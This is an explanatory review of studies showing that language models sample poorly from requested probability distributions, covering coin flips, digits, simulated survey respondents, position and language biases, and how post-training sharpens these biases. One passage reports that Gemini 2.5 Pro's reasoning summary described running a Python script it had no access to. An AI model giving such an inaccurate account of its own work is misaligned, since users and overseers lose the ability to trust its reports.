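Gemini 2.5 Pro almost never answered "1" when the requested share of 1s was below about 50%, and almost always did when it was higher. When asked for 1s 45% of the time, it answered "1" in two calls out of 100. All eight models in the study showed this abrupt jump.

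If a model is asked to choose between two answers with probabilities of 49% and 51% and always gives the likelier one, its total variation distance from the requested distribution is 0.49. Averaged over every possible request, the distance is 0.25. On a plot of actual against requested probability, this is the area of the two triangles between the model's step and the diagonal.

With three options, the models followed the step rule less consistently. Yang and Zhang fixed the probability of "1" at 40%, raised that of "2" from zero and gave "0" the remainder. When "2" had a probability of zero, all five models in this test answered "0" almost every time, consistent with the step rule. But when "2" had a probability of 10%, the share of "0" answers ranged from none to all, depending on the model, even though "0" was still the most likely option at 50%.

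The same thing happens when a model has to work out the odds itself. In one prompt, a fragment of RNA matches two genes equally well. Of the other fragments, 1,000 have matched only gene A and 1,500 only gene B, so the best way to preserve the ratio is to assign fragments that match both to A 40% of the time. Five models worked out the 40% but then almost never chose A. A laboratory that relied on them would undercount gene A.

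Some models follow the step less closely. When Jang and colleagues asked for a 70/30 split, the most common answer made up 77% of replies from GPT-5.4 and 83% from Llama 3.3 70B. It made up 99% or more of replies from Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek V3.2.

### Decimals, heights and coat colors

Decimals have no short list of options to count, so Zhao and colleagues used the Wasserstein distance, the average distance the model's numbers would have to move to match the target distribution. They tested 11 models on 15 distributions with 1,000 independent calls each.

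The scores are easier to interpret next to those of a model that always gives the same answer. For a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, always answering 0 gives a distance of about 0.80. The 11 models ranged from 0.27 to 0.83, and two of them did no better than the fixed answer. For decimals spread evenly between 0 and 1, always answering 0.5 gives a distance of 0.25. Eight models did somewhat better, scoring between 0.15 and 0.20, and three scored worse than 0.25.

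Only one of the 165 combinations of model and distribution passed the statistical test, although a perfect sampler would have passed about 99% of the time. The success was on one of the simplest targets, a 1 with probability 0.7 and a 0 otherwise. Six other models had distances of 0.31 or 0.32 on this target, about what a model gets by always answering 1.

The team also asked six models to write descriptions of a person in a coat, for use with an image generator. The prompt gave target distributions for the person's gender, ethnicity, height and coat color. Seven colors should have been equally common, but Llama 3.3 70B made 96% of the coats green. GPT-4o never described a Hispanic person, although the target was 20%, and made 33.5% of the people Asian when the target was 6.5%. The standard deviation of height should have been 10 cm, but it ranged from 0.9 to 5.6 cm across the models.

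These errors matter more than picking 42 too often, because someone who used such descriptions to build a demographically balanced set of images would get an unbalanced one. They might not notice, since each description looks reasonable on its own.

### The order of the options

Some of the bias comes from where an option appears in the prompt. When Gu and colleagues asked for a random choice from "left, right, up, down, fire", models favored "up". When the order was "up, down, left, right, fire", the models favored "left" and "right". They favored the third item both times, so the preference for "up" probably didn't come from the word itself.

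Yang and Zhang separated the effect of position from preferences for particular words by presenting 11 pairs of words in both orders and tracking one word from each pair. Each word was supposed to come up half the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the tracked words 75.5% of the time on average when they were listed first and 62.6% when they were listed second, a difference of about 13 percentage points. Some words were also favorites in either position. Gemini chose "sun" over "moon" 98% of the time across both orders, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 strongly favored "moon". Qwen 3 mostly chose whichever word came first.

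But these preferences disappeared when the researchers lowered the requested probability of the first word from 50% to 49%. Gemini then stopped choosing the first word in all 11 pairs, including "sun". So in a choice between two options, word and position seem to work mainly as tie-breakers.

Position also matters when a model writes the list itself. Zhao and colleagues had six models write 1,000 medical quiz questions each, one per call, and told them to place the right answer randomly and uniformly among A, B, C and D. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, put it at C in 54.6% of questions and at A in only 4.5%. GPT-4o put it at B in 46.8%.

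Newer models can be just as lopsided with four lettered options. In one prompt by Gu and colleagues, a security agent must choose one of four servers to inspect, each with equal probability. Over 1,024 calls, Gemini 3.1 Pro chose server C 70% of the time and server B 30%, and chose A or D only about three times. Gemini 3.5 Flash chose one of the servers in only about 0.1% of calls.

### The language and wording of the request

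A model's coin flips can be nearly fair in one language and badly biased in another. In *Evaluating Stochastic Collapse and Implicit Bias in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had seven models flip a fair coin 50 times in each of four languages, at temperature 1 and without reasoning. The table gives the share of flips that landed on the more common side.

| Model | English | Chinese | French | Spanish |
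|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 84% | 54% | 96% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 70% | 100% | 60% | 50% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 96% | 90% | 98% |
| Doubao Seed 1.6 | 94% | 96% | 70% | 78% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 66% | 52% | 64% | 72% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 64% | 98% | 66% | 78% |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 68% | 74% | 54% | 72% |

The favored side can also change with the language. Qwen 3.6 Plus gave heads 32% of the time in English and 74% in Chinese. Claude Sonnet 4.6 almost always gave tails, except in French, where it gave mostly heads.

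Fifty flips are too few to show that a coin is fair. In 50 flips of a fair coin, the more common side comes up about 56% of the time on average, so small differences in the table mean little. GPT-5.1's 54% in Chinese is consistent with a fair coin, but also with one that lands on that side 60% of the time. But the difference between 54% in Chinese and 98% in Spanish is much too large to be chance.

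The coin was one task in a benchmark of 200, which Zheng and colleagues score by normalized entropy. If option *k* makes up a share *p_k* of the answers and there are *K* options, the score is

−(the sum of *p_k* ln *p_k* over all options) ÷ ln *K*

The score equals 1 when all options are equally common and 0 when only one appears. On the 100 text tasks, Kimi K2.5 averaged 0.78 in English and 0.18 in Chinese. When asked for a random whole number from −10 to 10, it scored 0.73 in English but gave the same number every time in Chinese.

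Wording matters within a single language too. When Jang and colleagues directly asked GPT-4o to flip a coin, it answered heads 85% of the time. In a separate run with a different coin prompt, it chose one side 97.5% of the time. Adding the model's past frequencies to the prompt and asking it to correct them improved the split to about 80/20, but naming the bias and telling the model to counteract it gave 100/0.

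Models still chose unevenly when Zheng and colleagues replaced the letters A to D, which are familiar from exams, with shapes, Greek letters and random tags. Their choices shifted, but were often more uneven than before.

Models also show biases when choosing among pictures. In one task, they had to choose at random among four roses in a row, identical except that one had a blur too slight for people to notice casually. Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the blurred rose in 44 of 50 calls in English and in all 50 in Chinese. But the blurred rose was third in the row, so a preference for the third position could explain part of this. Kimi K2.5 and Doubao Seed 1.6 chose the second rose most often in English.

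### Do the sampler's settings help?

Changing the sampling settings, which can flatten uneven probabilities, did not make the outputs match the requested distributions in tests by Gu and colleagues. They varied the temperature from 0 to 2, top-p from 0.1 to 1 and top-k from 10 to no limit, changing one setting at a time and leaving the others at their recommended values. For evenly distributed digits, every setting tested failed. For the normal distribution, the best result came at temperature 1.8, but a fair sampler would do that badly only about seven times in 100 million.

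Lowering top-p or top-k could hardly have helped, since that only removes options. Higher temperatures moved the results closer to the target, but they don't change the ranking of the options. If the answer is a single token, a favorite such as 42 stays the most probable at every temperature, and raising the temperature only shrinks its lead.

Temperature is even less suited to uneven targets. Raising it pushes two options towards 50/50, so if the request is for 10/90, any increase after the model reaches that split moves it away from the target. Yang and Zhang found that Gemini 2.5 Pro didn't reach that point. At temperature 2, the maximum that Google allowed, its answers followed nearly the same step as at the default of 1.

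Jang and colleagues also varied temperature and top-p in simulated surveys, where GPT-4o answered as people with different demographic profiles, and compared its answers with real survey results. On 13 questions, raising the temperature from 1 to 1.5 reduced the average total variation distance only from 0.479 to 0.463. Lowering top-p from 1 to values as low as 0.5 changed the distance by less than 0.01.

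### Do different models share favorites?

Asking several models instead of one adds variety only if their favorites differ. The six models in the table of favorite numbers had five different favorites, and two models shared 42.

*The One-Word Census* (Parikh, 2026) gave 105 models 96 short prompts, such as "Name a tree", eight times each and asked for one-word replies. Across all models, 95% of the trees were oaks, 95% of the tools were hammers and 92% of the flowers were roses. In 28 of the 96 categories, one answer made up at least 80% of replies. Even when the prompt was just "Pick a word", 46% of the answers were "serendipity".

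These prompts didn't ask for a random choice, so a model that always answers "oak" has followed its instructions. The results show which answers models give by default, not how well they randomize. The pooled figures also don't show how much any one model varies. The 46% for "serendipity" could come from nearly half the models saying it every time, or from all of them saying it nearly half the time.

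The models often agreed on a second choice too. When the condiment wasn't ketchup, it was mustard 91% of the time. This resembles GPT-4o's switch from 42 to 37 and suggests that banning the most common answer would often make different models settle on the same next one.

Gu and colleagues suggest that numbers such as 42 are favorites because they appear often in training text. Parikh found that word frequency explains only part of the pattern. Within a category, models tended to pick more frequent words more often, but the top answer was the most frequent word in just 14 of the 96 categories. "Serendipity" ranked 113th in frequency among the 122 words that models picked. People also have favorites, but the models' answers were more concentrated than people's in 18 of the 20 categories with human data.

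Parikh compared models by scoring how surprising each one's answers would be to someone who knew all the other models' answers. The score for an answer is −log₂ of its share among the other models' replies, with a small adjustment for answers that no other model gave. An answer with a 50% share scores 1 bit, and one with a 25% share scores 2 bits. Average scores ran from 1.00 for Claude Opus 4.5 to 5.30 for Phi-4, a small Microsoft model. Recent releases were still near the low end, with GPT-6.1 Sol at 1.24 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 at 1.98.

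A model can score high without being random. Claude Fable 5 named gouda in all eight calls, while most other models named a different cheese. It would therefore add variety only when used alongside other models.

### Which models come closest?

In tests by Jang and colleagues, GPT-5.4 did best at picking random numbers from 1 to 100. Its most common answer, 73, made up only 11% of its answers, and it gave 59 different numbers. That is far better than GPT-4o, but a fair sampler would give about 87. When asked to flip a fair coin, GPT-5.4 split its answers about 70/30.

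Gemini 3 Flash did better with the coin. Its split was about 55.5/44.5 over 200 calls, which is 1.6 standard deviations from even and so consistent with a fair coin. But the same model answered 42 in 91% of calls, so a good result on one kind of random choice is evidently a poor predictor of results on another.

Zheng and colleagues argue that stronger models are worse at making random choices, because models ranked higher in a public popularity contest tended to get lower benchmark scores. But that comparison covers only seven models from different companies, and GPT-5.4 did better than GPT-4o, contrary to their claim.

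The most impressive results in their paper are for random four-digit PINs. Most models scored above 0.87 and Qwen 3.6 Plus scored 0.99, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 kept repeating the same PIN. But the high scores can't have been calculated from whole PINs. The team made only 50 calls, and there are 10,000 possible PINs, so even 50 different answers would give a normalized entropy of ln 50/ln 10,000, or 0.42. The scores would make sense if they were calculated from individual digits, in which case some models used the ten digits almost equally often. Using the digits equally often is much easier than choosing PINs at random. A model that divided its answers evenly among five PINs could do it, and an attacker would need at most five guesses.

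## Can models describe a distribution better than they can draw from it?

A model that answers A in all 200 calls can still state that A should come up 70% of the time. To see how general this gap is, Jang and colleagues gave GPT-4o five tasks and asked for the result in ten ways. The tasks were a fair coin, a 70/30 choice and three distributions over five options: one even, one with most of its weight on the two ends, and one with half its weight on a single option.

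Eight of the prompts asked for one draw per call, with 200 calls for each task. The other two asked for the whole distribution in one response. The table gives the average total variation distance from the target across the five tasks.

| Request | Mean distance |
|---|---|
| One draw, with no extra help | 0.52 |
| One draw, after a report of the model's past frequencies | 0.47 |
| One draw, after an apology for unclear instructions | 0.48 |
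| One draw, after a report of what "the assistant" did in the past | 0.50 |
| One draw, with the bias named and an order to counteract it | 0.52 |
| One draw, after 20 examples in the right proportions | 0.50 |
| One draw, after four silent reasoning steps | 0.43 |
| One draw, computed step by step from a number the model makes up | 0.48 |
| A list of 20 draws | 0.03 |
| Probabilities, from which an outside program draws | 0.03 |

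A model that always gave the likeliest option would have an average distance of 0.54 on these tasks, so most of the advice in the prompts helped very little. The two partial successes were silent reasoning, which cut the distance for the coin to 0.11 (a split of about 61/39), and naming the bias, which cut the distance for the 70/30 choice to 0.125. But naming the bias made the results worse on three of the five tasks. On the two uneven five-way tasks, the distance was higher than if the model had always picked the likeliest option, so naming the bias evidently pushed GPT-4o towards options that should have been rarer.

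The list worked just as well for five other models: GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Llama 3.3 70B, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek V3.2. The largest distance on any task was 0.05. With single draws, the distance was above 0.20 in 21 of the 25 combinations of model and task.

### Is this a fair comparison?

Describing a distribution is much easier than drawing from it. The prompt contains the numbers 0.70 and 0.30, so the model only has to copy them. The correct description is also the same on every run, so a model that puts nearly all its probability on one answer can still get it right. To draw correctly, that model has to leave 30% of the probability on B.

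In the last row of the table, the model writes down the probabilities once, at temperature 0, and a standard Python library makes the 200 draws, so all the randomness comes from the library. With so few draws, even a perfect description would score about 0.04 on average, so the score of 0.03 is no evidence of error in the model's description.

Jang and colleagues accept that describing a distribution is easier than drawing from it, and consider that a reason to do it. The comparison is fair for someone who needs the right frequencies, since they can choose the easier method. It is weaker evidence for their claim that the model "knows" the distribution, because copying two numbers from a prompt requires very little knowledge. The RNA problem tested this better, because the models had to work out the 40% themselves before failing to act on it. Opinion surveys are a stronger test still, since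 the prompt gives no numbers from which the model could calculate the answer.

### Simulated respondents and described opinions

Silicon sampling is the use of language models as stand-ins for survey respondents. Jang and colleagues tested the method on 100 questions with five-point answer scales from the Pew Research Center, an American polling organization. They wrote 100 profiles that gave race, sex, age, education, income and party, and GPT-4o answered every question once for each profile.

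The pooled answers had an average distance of 0.46 from Pew's results. When the team dropped the profiles and asked GPT-4o directly what share of the population would give each answer, the distance was 0.22.

A profile with six characteristics fits many people, and they disagree with one another. The model's answers should therefore vary across calls, even though a real person's opinion doesn't change every time someone asks. If the model always gives the most typical answer for the profile, the minority views in each group disappear. In a separate test, GPT-4o gave the same answer in all 50 calls for 57 of 100 profile-question pairs.

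The gap was also not explained by a poor match between the profiles and the people who answered a particular Pew question. When the team built new profiles from the actual respondents, the distance was 0.48, no better than before. Nor was the gap limited to opinions the model happened to know about. On the 25 questions it described worst, its descriptions were still closer to Pew's results than its simulated respondents were, with distances of 0.34 and 0.49.

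Three smaller open models showed the same pattern. For Qwen3-8B, for example, the distance was 0.47 with simulated respondents and 0.24 with a description.

A distance of 0.22 is still large. Pew also publishes its results, so a model may have been trained on some of them, and it might do worse on a population that nobody has surveyed. Jang and colleagues point out that nobody could check the model's description of such a population in advance.

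A description of the distribution doesn't help someone who needs individual respondents, for instance to simulate conversations between them. For such cases, the team randomly varied the order of the options, the wording of the question and the place of the profile in the prompt, which gave 36 possible combinations. This reduced the distance from 0.46 to 0.36 with the same number of calls. In a smaller test on 13 questions, varying the order and wording produced almost all of the improvement, while changing only spaces, punctuation and opening words produced 13% of it.

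The added randomness comes from the program that chooses the wording. The model may still favor one answer for each version of the prompt, but that answer changes from version to version. Almost any variety would reduce the distance when a model starts out repeating one answer, so the team also checked whether the variety was realistic. On 25 questions with enough data, the difference between Democratic and Republican profiles went in the same direction as in Pew's data 76% of the time, up from 64%. But on eight questions with only two options, the method increased the distance for Qwen2.5-7B from 0.15 to 0.22.

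### Verbalized Sampling

Asking a model to describe a distribution also works when the possible answers are not known beforehand. Verbalized Sampling, a method Jiayi Zhang and others proposed in 2025, prompts the model for several candidate answers with a probability for each. For example, a user could ask for five bakery names with probabilities, and a program could then draw one according to those probabilities. Gu and colleagues describe the method as a way to get more varied responses, which is a looser aim than matching a particular distribution.

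On the Pew questions, Verbalized Sampling did about as well as asking directly for a distribution, with a distance of 0.23 versus 0.22. Jang and colleagues consider the two requests to have the same structure.

The final draw should come from outside the model, because if the model wrote five names and then chose one itself, it would be back to making a single draw. The stated probabilities may not match how often the model would give each answer in separate calls. In tests by Kirchhof and colleagues, models often listed answers that they would not themselves have given. This may be an advantage with Verbalized Sampling, because the user wants a wider range of answers than the model usually gives.

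### How a list gets its totals right

A model can balance the totals in a list only if the list has enough entries. Jang and colleagues tested lists of different lengths, 40 of each.

| List length | Fair coin | Even five-way | Uneven five-way |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.00 | 0.24 | 0.30 |
| 5 | 0.06 | 0.00 | 0.20 |
| 10 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 20 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

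A list of one is a single draw, and it failed in the usual way. In longer lists, GPT-4o seems to have been filling quotas, because the distance dropped to almost nothing at the shortest length that could match the targets exactly. That length is two for coin flips, with one head and one tail, and five for an even choice among five options, with each used once. The uneven task had targets of 50%, 20%, 10%, 10% and 10%, so an exact match takes ten entries, with counts of 5, 2, 1, 1 and 1. With only five entries on that task, the closest possible counts give a distance of 0.20, which is what the team measured.

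Yang and Zhang examined this balancing one answer at a time by repeating their test with "1" and "0" but requesting two answers in the same response. The first answer switched from "0" to "1" when the requested share of "1" reached 50%, as before. The second answer became "1" more often as the requested share rose, until it was almost always "1" at 49%. Just above 50%, it dropped back to nearly always "0".

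This makes sense if the second answer corrects the first. At 49%, the first answer is "0", so a "1" brings the total to one out of two. At 51%, the first answer is "1", so a "0" gives the same total. Four other models also produced the zigzag. With three answers per response, the third answer followed an even more complicated pattern.

The size of the remaining error fits this explanation fairly well. Suppose a model rounds the requested share to the nearest count that it can produce with *D* answers. Averaged over all possible requests, its error would be

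1/(4*D*)

This gives 0.25 for one answer, 0.125 for two, 0.083 for three and 0.025 for ten. Converted to the same scale, the errors Yang and Zhang measured for Gemini 2.5 Pro were 0.125 with two answers, about 0.06 with three and about 0.035 with ten. So Gemini matched rounding with two answers, did somewhat better with three and somewhat worse with ten.

### Why the right totals are not enough

A fair coin gives exactly ten heads in 20 flips only 17.6% of the time, because 184,756 of the 1,048,576 equally likely sequences contain ten heads. Totals of 8 and 12 heads each come up about 12% of the time. A model that always writes lists with ten heads matches the coin's 50% rate of heads but not its variation from one list to the next.

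The lists in the ten-prompt comparison were too regular in this way. For the even five-way task, Jang and colleagues pooled ten lists of 20 and found a distance of exactly 0 from the even distribution, so each option came up 40 times. A fair sampler would do that about once in 28,500 attempts. The order was also nearly the same in every list. The rank correlation between lists was at least 0.966 on all five tasks, whereas independent draws would average about 0.

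Heads and tails tended to alternate within the coin lists. The reported correlation between neighboring flips implies that about 14 of the 19 neighboring pairs differed, compared with an average of 9.5 for a fair coin. In the uneven five-way task, GPT-4o instead wrote equal values in blocks.

People who make up coin flips also switch sides too often. In 2024, Van Koevering and Kleinberg studied how random and humanlike language models' coin flips were, and Harrison compared a model with people on producing random numbers. Models could have learned this human habit from their training text, which would explain the alternation in the coin lists but probably not the blocks.

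The missing variation can matter in practice. Suppose someone simulates groups of ten patients, each with a 15% risk of a side effect. About 20% of such groups should have no cases, 35% should have exactly one, and 18% should have three or more. Yang and Zhang asked each model 1,000 times for ten answers, each with a 15% chance of being "1". Most models' responses clustered heavily around exactly one "1", and Qwen 3 gave none in 98.8% of its responses. A hospital that planned its staffing from these simulations would rarely see a group with several cases.

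Yang and Zhang also looked for ways to get a single good draw from such a response. Taking only the last answer worked poorly, because Gemini's ninth and tenth answers were each further from the target than the average over all ten. They suggest that picking one answer at random from a shuffled list may not work either, since the number of 1s varies too little from list to list. This seems too pessimistic if the user takes only one answer from each list. The chance of getting a "1" is then the average share of 1s across the lists, however much that share varies. That average can still be wrong. If every list of ten contains exactly one "1", the chance is 10% even when the target is 15%. The model also has to generate ten answers for the user to get one, and the random pick has to come from outside the model.

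### What happens in longer batches?

Zhao and colleagues also asked their 11 models for 1,000 values in a single response, which gave the models room to balance their totals but also more chances to make mistakes. The best model, GPT-4o, passed the statistical tests for six of the 15 distributions, and the median model passed one. In the independent calls, ten of the 11 had passed none. For decimals spread evenly between 0 and 1, the typical Wasserstein distance fell from about 0.15 in independent calls to about 0.01 in batches.

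Passing such a test doesn't show that a batch is random, because the test only detects frequencies that are too far from the target, not ones that are too close. GPT-4o's result in the 70/30 task passed with a share of 1s within 0.00004 of the target, whereas a fair sampler would typically miss by about 0.012 with 1,000 draws.

Zhao and colleagues then varied the length of the batch from 50 to 2,000 values for DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2. The distance first improved and then grew steadily beyond about 1,000 values. They describe the change with an identity:

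error at length *N* = error at the shortest length − correction + drift

Correction is the largest drop in error so far, and drift is how far the error has risen since its lowest point. If the error starts at 0.30, falls to 0.10 and later rises to 0.25, the correction is 0.20 and the drift is 0.15. These measures separate the two effects but don't explain why drift occurs. The distance also rose gradually with the number of independent calls, which is odd because independent calls should not be affected by how many others there are.

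In a batch published by Gu and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Pro drifted from digits in an irregular order to a repeating cycle of ten digits, then to other cycles, and finally to counting from 0 to 9 over and over. Its reasoning summary described running a Python script, although the model had no access to one.

The models did not even reliably return the number of values requested. Gu and colleagues asked for 1,024, but some of Gemini's responses contained more than 10,000. In one example, Qwen3-32B gave ten values followed by an ellipsis and suggested that the user run code to get the rest. For the normal distribution, even the overall frequencies in Gemini's batches did not match the target, and the batches always started with numbers from a very narrow range.

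### Does it help to show a model its earlier draws?

In sequential sampling, Gemini 2.5 Pro produced each digit roughly equally often when it could read its full history, but the order of the digits looked less random. In one run that Gu and colleagues published, the first ten values were ten different digits, and so were the next ten. A fair sampler would start like this about once in 7.6 million runs. No digit appeared twice in a row in the first 60 values, whereas a fair sampler would produce about six such repeats on average.

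The team confirmed the tendency by measuring autocorrelation, the correlation between each value and the one a fixed number of places earlier. With the full history in the prompt, the correlations were slightly negative up to about ten places back, so Gemini tended to move away from recent values. With only the last value, the correlations were strong and changed sign with each additional place back.

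Gemini's reasoning usually included the correct principle, that a new draw should be independent of earlier ones. For example, when told that it had previously drawn a 2, Gemini described this as a "red herring." But its draws still depended on the earlier ones.

The full history helped less with other tasks and models. Gemini's draws from the normal distribution improved but still didn't match the distribution, and Qwen3-32B had trouble even with the digits. The method is also slow, because the calls have to run one after another.

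Earlier draws can help in a different way if they come from a source that already has the right frequencies. According to Gu and colleagues' summary of *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* (Gupta et al., 2025), models were biased when they flipped a coin without examples, but came closer to the target when the prompt contained a sequence of actual flips.

A Bayesian rule combines an initial expectation with evidence. Suppose a model's bias towards heads carries as much weight as 20 earlier flips, 17 of them heads. If the model then reads 100 flips that include 30 heads, its estimate of the chance of heads becomes (17 + 30)/(20 + 100), or about 39%. After 1,000 flips with 300 heads, it is about 31%. Examples could outweigh a percentage stated in the prompt in the same way, if the model gives the statement a fixed weight and counts every flip as new evidence.

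This works only if the examples are accurate. If the model uses its own biased flips as evidence about the coin, it will estimate that heads comes up 85% of the time and keep flipping with the same bias. Gemini's digits became more evenly distributed with the full history because it instead avoided values it had used recently.

In the ten-prompt comparison, Jang and colleagues put 20 balanced flips in the prompt, and GPT-4o still chose the same side 98.5% of the time. Under the rule above, that many flips would reduce a starting bias of 85% to about 68%. More examples might have helped, or the result may depend on how the prompt presents them. Continuing a long sequence of flips is close to plain text prediction, but GPT-4o had to answer a new request after reading the examples. It may have treated them as another description of a target that it could already describe.

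## Does training cause the bias, and can training remove it?

Post-training adds much of the bias, but base models are biased too. Researchers can see what post-training changed by comparing a base model with the assistant built from it, since both have the same network design.

Gu and colleagues compared two such pairs on picking a random digit from 0 to 9, using first-token probabilities with reasoning turned off. The last column gives the total variation distance from a uniform distribution.

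| Model | Most probable digit | Least probable digit | Distance from even |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, base | 13.5% | 5.0% | 0.12 |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning version | 66.2% | under 0.01% | 0.77 |
| OLMo 3 7B, base | 13.6% | 5.7% | 0.11 |
| OLMo 3 7B, reasoning version | 69.4% | 0.02% | 0.65 |

The base version of Qwen3-8B makes 2, 3 and 5 almost three times as probable as 9. Over 1,024 calls, it would fail the chi-square test that the assistants failed. But its answers would vary more than those of the reasoning version of OLMo 3, which would answer 3 in most calls.

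In *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, West and Potts (2025) found the same pattern in Llama 3.1 8B and 70B. They compared the base models with four post-trained versions, one from Meta and three from Tulu 3, an openly published training recipe. Each model gave 1,500 valid answers when asked for a random whole number from 0 to 10. The post-trained models' answers were about ten times as far from an even distribution as the base models' answers, or more, and Meta's version answered 7 most of the time.

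The base models also answered 7 most often, but by a much smaller margin. This suggests that the bias toward 7 comes from the training text, where people who pick a "random" number often pick 7, and that post-training exaggerates it. The 70B models' answers were less evenly distributed than the 8B models' answers, both before and after post-training.

West and Potts tested whether the base models gave more even answers only because their probabilities were more spread out in general. Using the 8B models, they raised each post-trained model's temperature until its first-token probabilities were at least as spread out as the base model's. The post-trained models' answers were still less even, because much of the extra spread went to tokens that were not valid answers.

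When the models wrote ten numbers in one response, the base model no longer always had the most even totals across the numbers. At 70B, the three Tulu versions had more even totals than the base model. But the most common list from every post-trained model contained no repeated number, and a fair sampler would produce a list like that only about once in 650 lists. The base models' lists most often had three repeats, as random lists do.

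### Base models miss uneven targets too

Jang and colleagues compared base and post-trained models from three families on the five targets from their ten-prompt comparison. The table gives distances for the three uneven targets, in the order Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B, Qwen2.5 7B. The second column shows what a model would score if it ignored the percentages and chose evenly among the options.

| Target | Even choice | Base models | Post-trained models |
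|---|---|---|---|
| 70/30 | 0.20 | 0.15, 0.03, 0.08 | 0.02, 0.30, 0.30 |
| 40/10/0/10/40 | 0.40 | 0.33, 0.37, 0.30 | 0.35, 0.73, 0.60 |
| 50/20/10/10/10 | 0.30 | 0.30, 0.32, 0.36 | 0.45, 0.49, 0.50 |
| Average of all five targets | 0.18 | 0.19, 0.20, 0.20 | 0.34, 0.45, 0.54 |

The average was worse after post-training in every family. Qwen2.5 became as bad as a model that always gives the likeliest option.

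But the base models' averages are no better than those of a model that ignores the percentages. On the last uneven target, none of them did better than choosing evenly would. They did better on the 70/30 target, where Mistral's base model came within 0.03. Much of their advantage on this panel therefore comes from spreading their answers out, which suits the two even targets. That advantage is much weaker evidence that base models can follow requested odds.

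Post-training doesn't always make a model worse at randomizing. After post-training, Llama's distance from the 70/30 target fell from 0.15 to 0.02, although its coin flips became more biased, going from about 55/45 to about 91/9.

Post-training also did not harm the model's ability to write out a whole distribution. In lists of 20 draws, the base Llama model had an average distance of about 0.08, compared with 0.06 after post-training. So the difference between describing a distribution and drawing from it grew mainly because drawing got worse.

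### Turning post-training up and down

Base models often fail to follow a bare instruction, so Jang's team gave them three worked examples before each request, while the post-trained models got none. This is a problem for the comparison because the examples might have made the base models' answers more varied.

To rule this out, the researchers used the same prompt throughout and changed only the network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. They subtracted the base model's weights from the post-trained model's and added back a fraction of the difference:

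new weights = base weights + *α* × (post-trained weights − base weights)

If a weight is 2.0 in the base model and 2.4 after post-training, an *α* of 0.5 makes it 2.2 and an *α* of 1.25 makes it 2.5. The table gives the average distance over the five targets. For OLMo 2, the difference covers only the first stage of post-training.

| *α* | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 | 1.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
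| OLMo 2 7B | 0.236 | 0.234 | 0.254 | 0.274 | 0.317 | 0.410 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.198 | 0.248 | 0.291 | 0.379 | 0.459 | 0.519 |

The errors grew almost steadily with *α*, and kept growing past the point where the developers had stopped. Over the same range, the average probability of the top answer rose from 0.40 to 0.55 in OLMo 2 and from 0.59 to 0.95 in Qwen2.5. Because the prompt was the same each time, these changes must come from the weights. But the weight difference includes every effect of post-training, so the experiment can't show which parts of post-training increased the errors.

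Further training does not always have this effect. Qwen2.5-Coder is the same base model trained on trillions more tokens, largely computer code, without being taught to follow instructions. Its average distance was 0.168, slightly better than the base model's 0.203. The instruction-following version scored 0.540.

OLMo 2's developers released a copy of the model after each stage of post-training, so Jang's team could also see when the errors grew:

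| Stage | What the model learns from | Average distance |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | Ordinary text | 0.236 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | Example answers to copy | 0.321 |
| Direct preference optimization | Pairs of answers, one marked as better | 0.411 |
| Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards | Rewards for answers that a program can check | 0.442 |

Each stage starts from the model produced by the previous one, so the small rise at the end doesn't show that verifiable rewards are harmless. They might harm a model more if it hadn't been through the other two stages. All these matched comparisons by Jang and colleagues use models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading commercial models, whose base versions are generally not public.

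### How a small reward difference becomes a large bias

There is a good mathematical reason to expect reward training to sharpen a choice. Developers usually combine the reward with a penalty for moving away from the starting model, so that the model doesn't forget how to write normally. Suppose a model gives answer A with probability *q* before training and *p* afterwards, and the two answers earn rewards *r_A* and *r_B*. With a penalty of strength *β*, training tries to maximize

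*p* *r_A* + (1 − *p*) *r_B* − *β* [*p* ln(*p*/*q*) + (1 − *p*) ln((1 − *p*)/(1 − *q*))]

The part in square brackets is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the new and old probabilities. At the maximum, a tiny change in *p* makes no difference, so the derivative is zero:

*r_A* − *r_B* − *β* [ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)) − ln(*q*/(1 − *q*))] = 0

Rearranging this gives

new odds of A = old odds of A × exp((*r_A* − *r_B*)/*β*)

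*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves the general version for any number of answers. If the model starts at 50/50, A earns 0.1 more reward than B, and *β* is 0.05, the odds of A are multiplied by *e*², or about 7.4, and the split becomes about 88/12. A reward difference of 0.2 would make it 98/2.

The formula also implies that an answer that starts with a nonzero probability never reaches exactly zero. The same paper presents this as a guarantee against mode collapse, in which a model gives only one or a few answers, but it does little to keep a coin flip fair. The formula adds the reward difference divided by *β* to the gap between the logits, so with *β* at 0.05, a reward difference of 0.7 is enough to create a gap of 14, like those in GPT-4o.

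If two answers earn the same reward, training doesn't change the odds between them, so it neither creates a bias nor removes one. For example, a model that starts at 85/15 between heads and tails stays at 85/15.

*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes mode collapse to the goal of maximizing the average reward. Without a penalty, the best strategy is to give the highest-scoring answer every time, however small its lead. The penalty only restrains this tendency, so developers have to tune it carefully.

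Heads might earn more than tails because the people or programs that score answers have slight preferences of their own. West and Potts found a related preference in a small contest between poems, where readers' overall preferences tended to agree with their ratings of pleasantness (a rank correlation of 0.34) but not of originality (−0.08). The base model wrote the most original poem on all four topics, and post-trained models wrote the most pleasant ones. Nobody in these studies measured the rewards that models had earned for coin flips or random numbers, so the formula shows only how the bias could arise.

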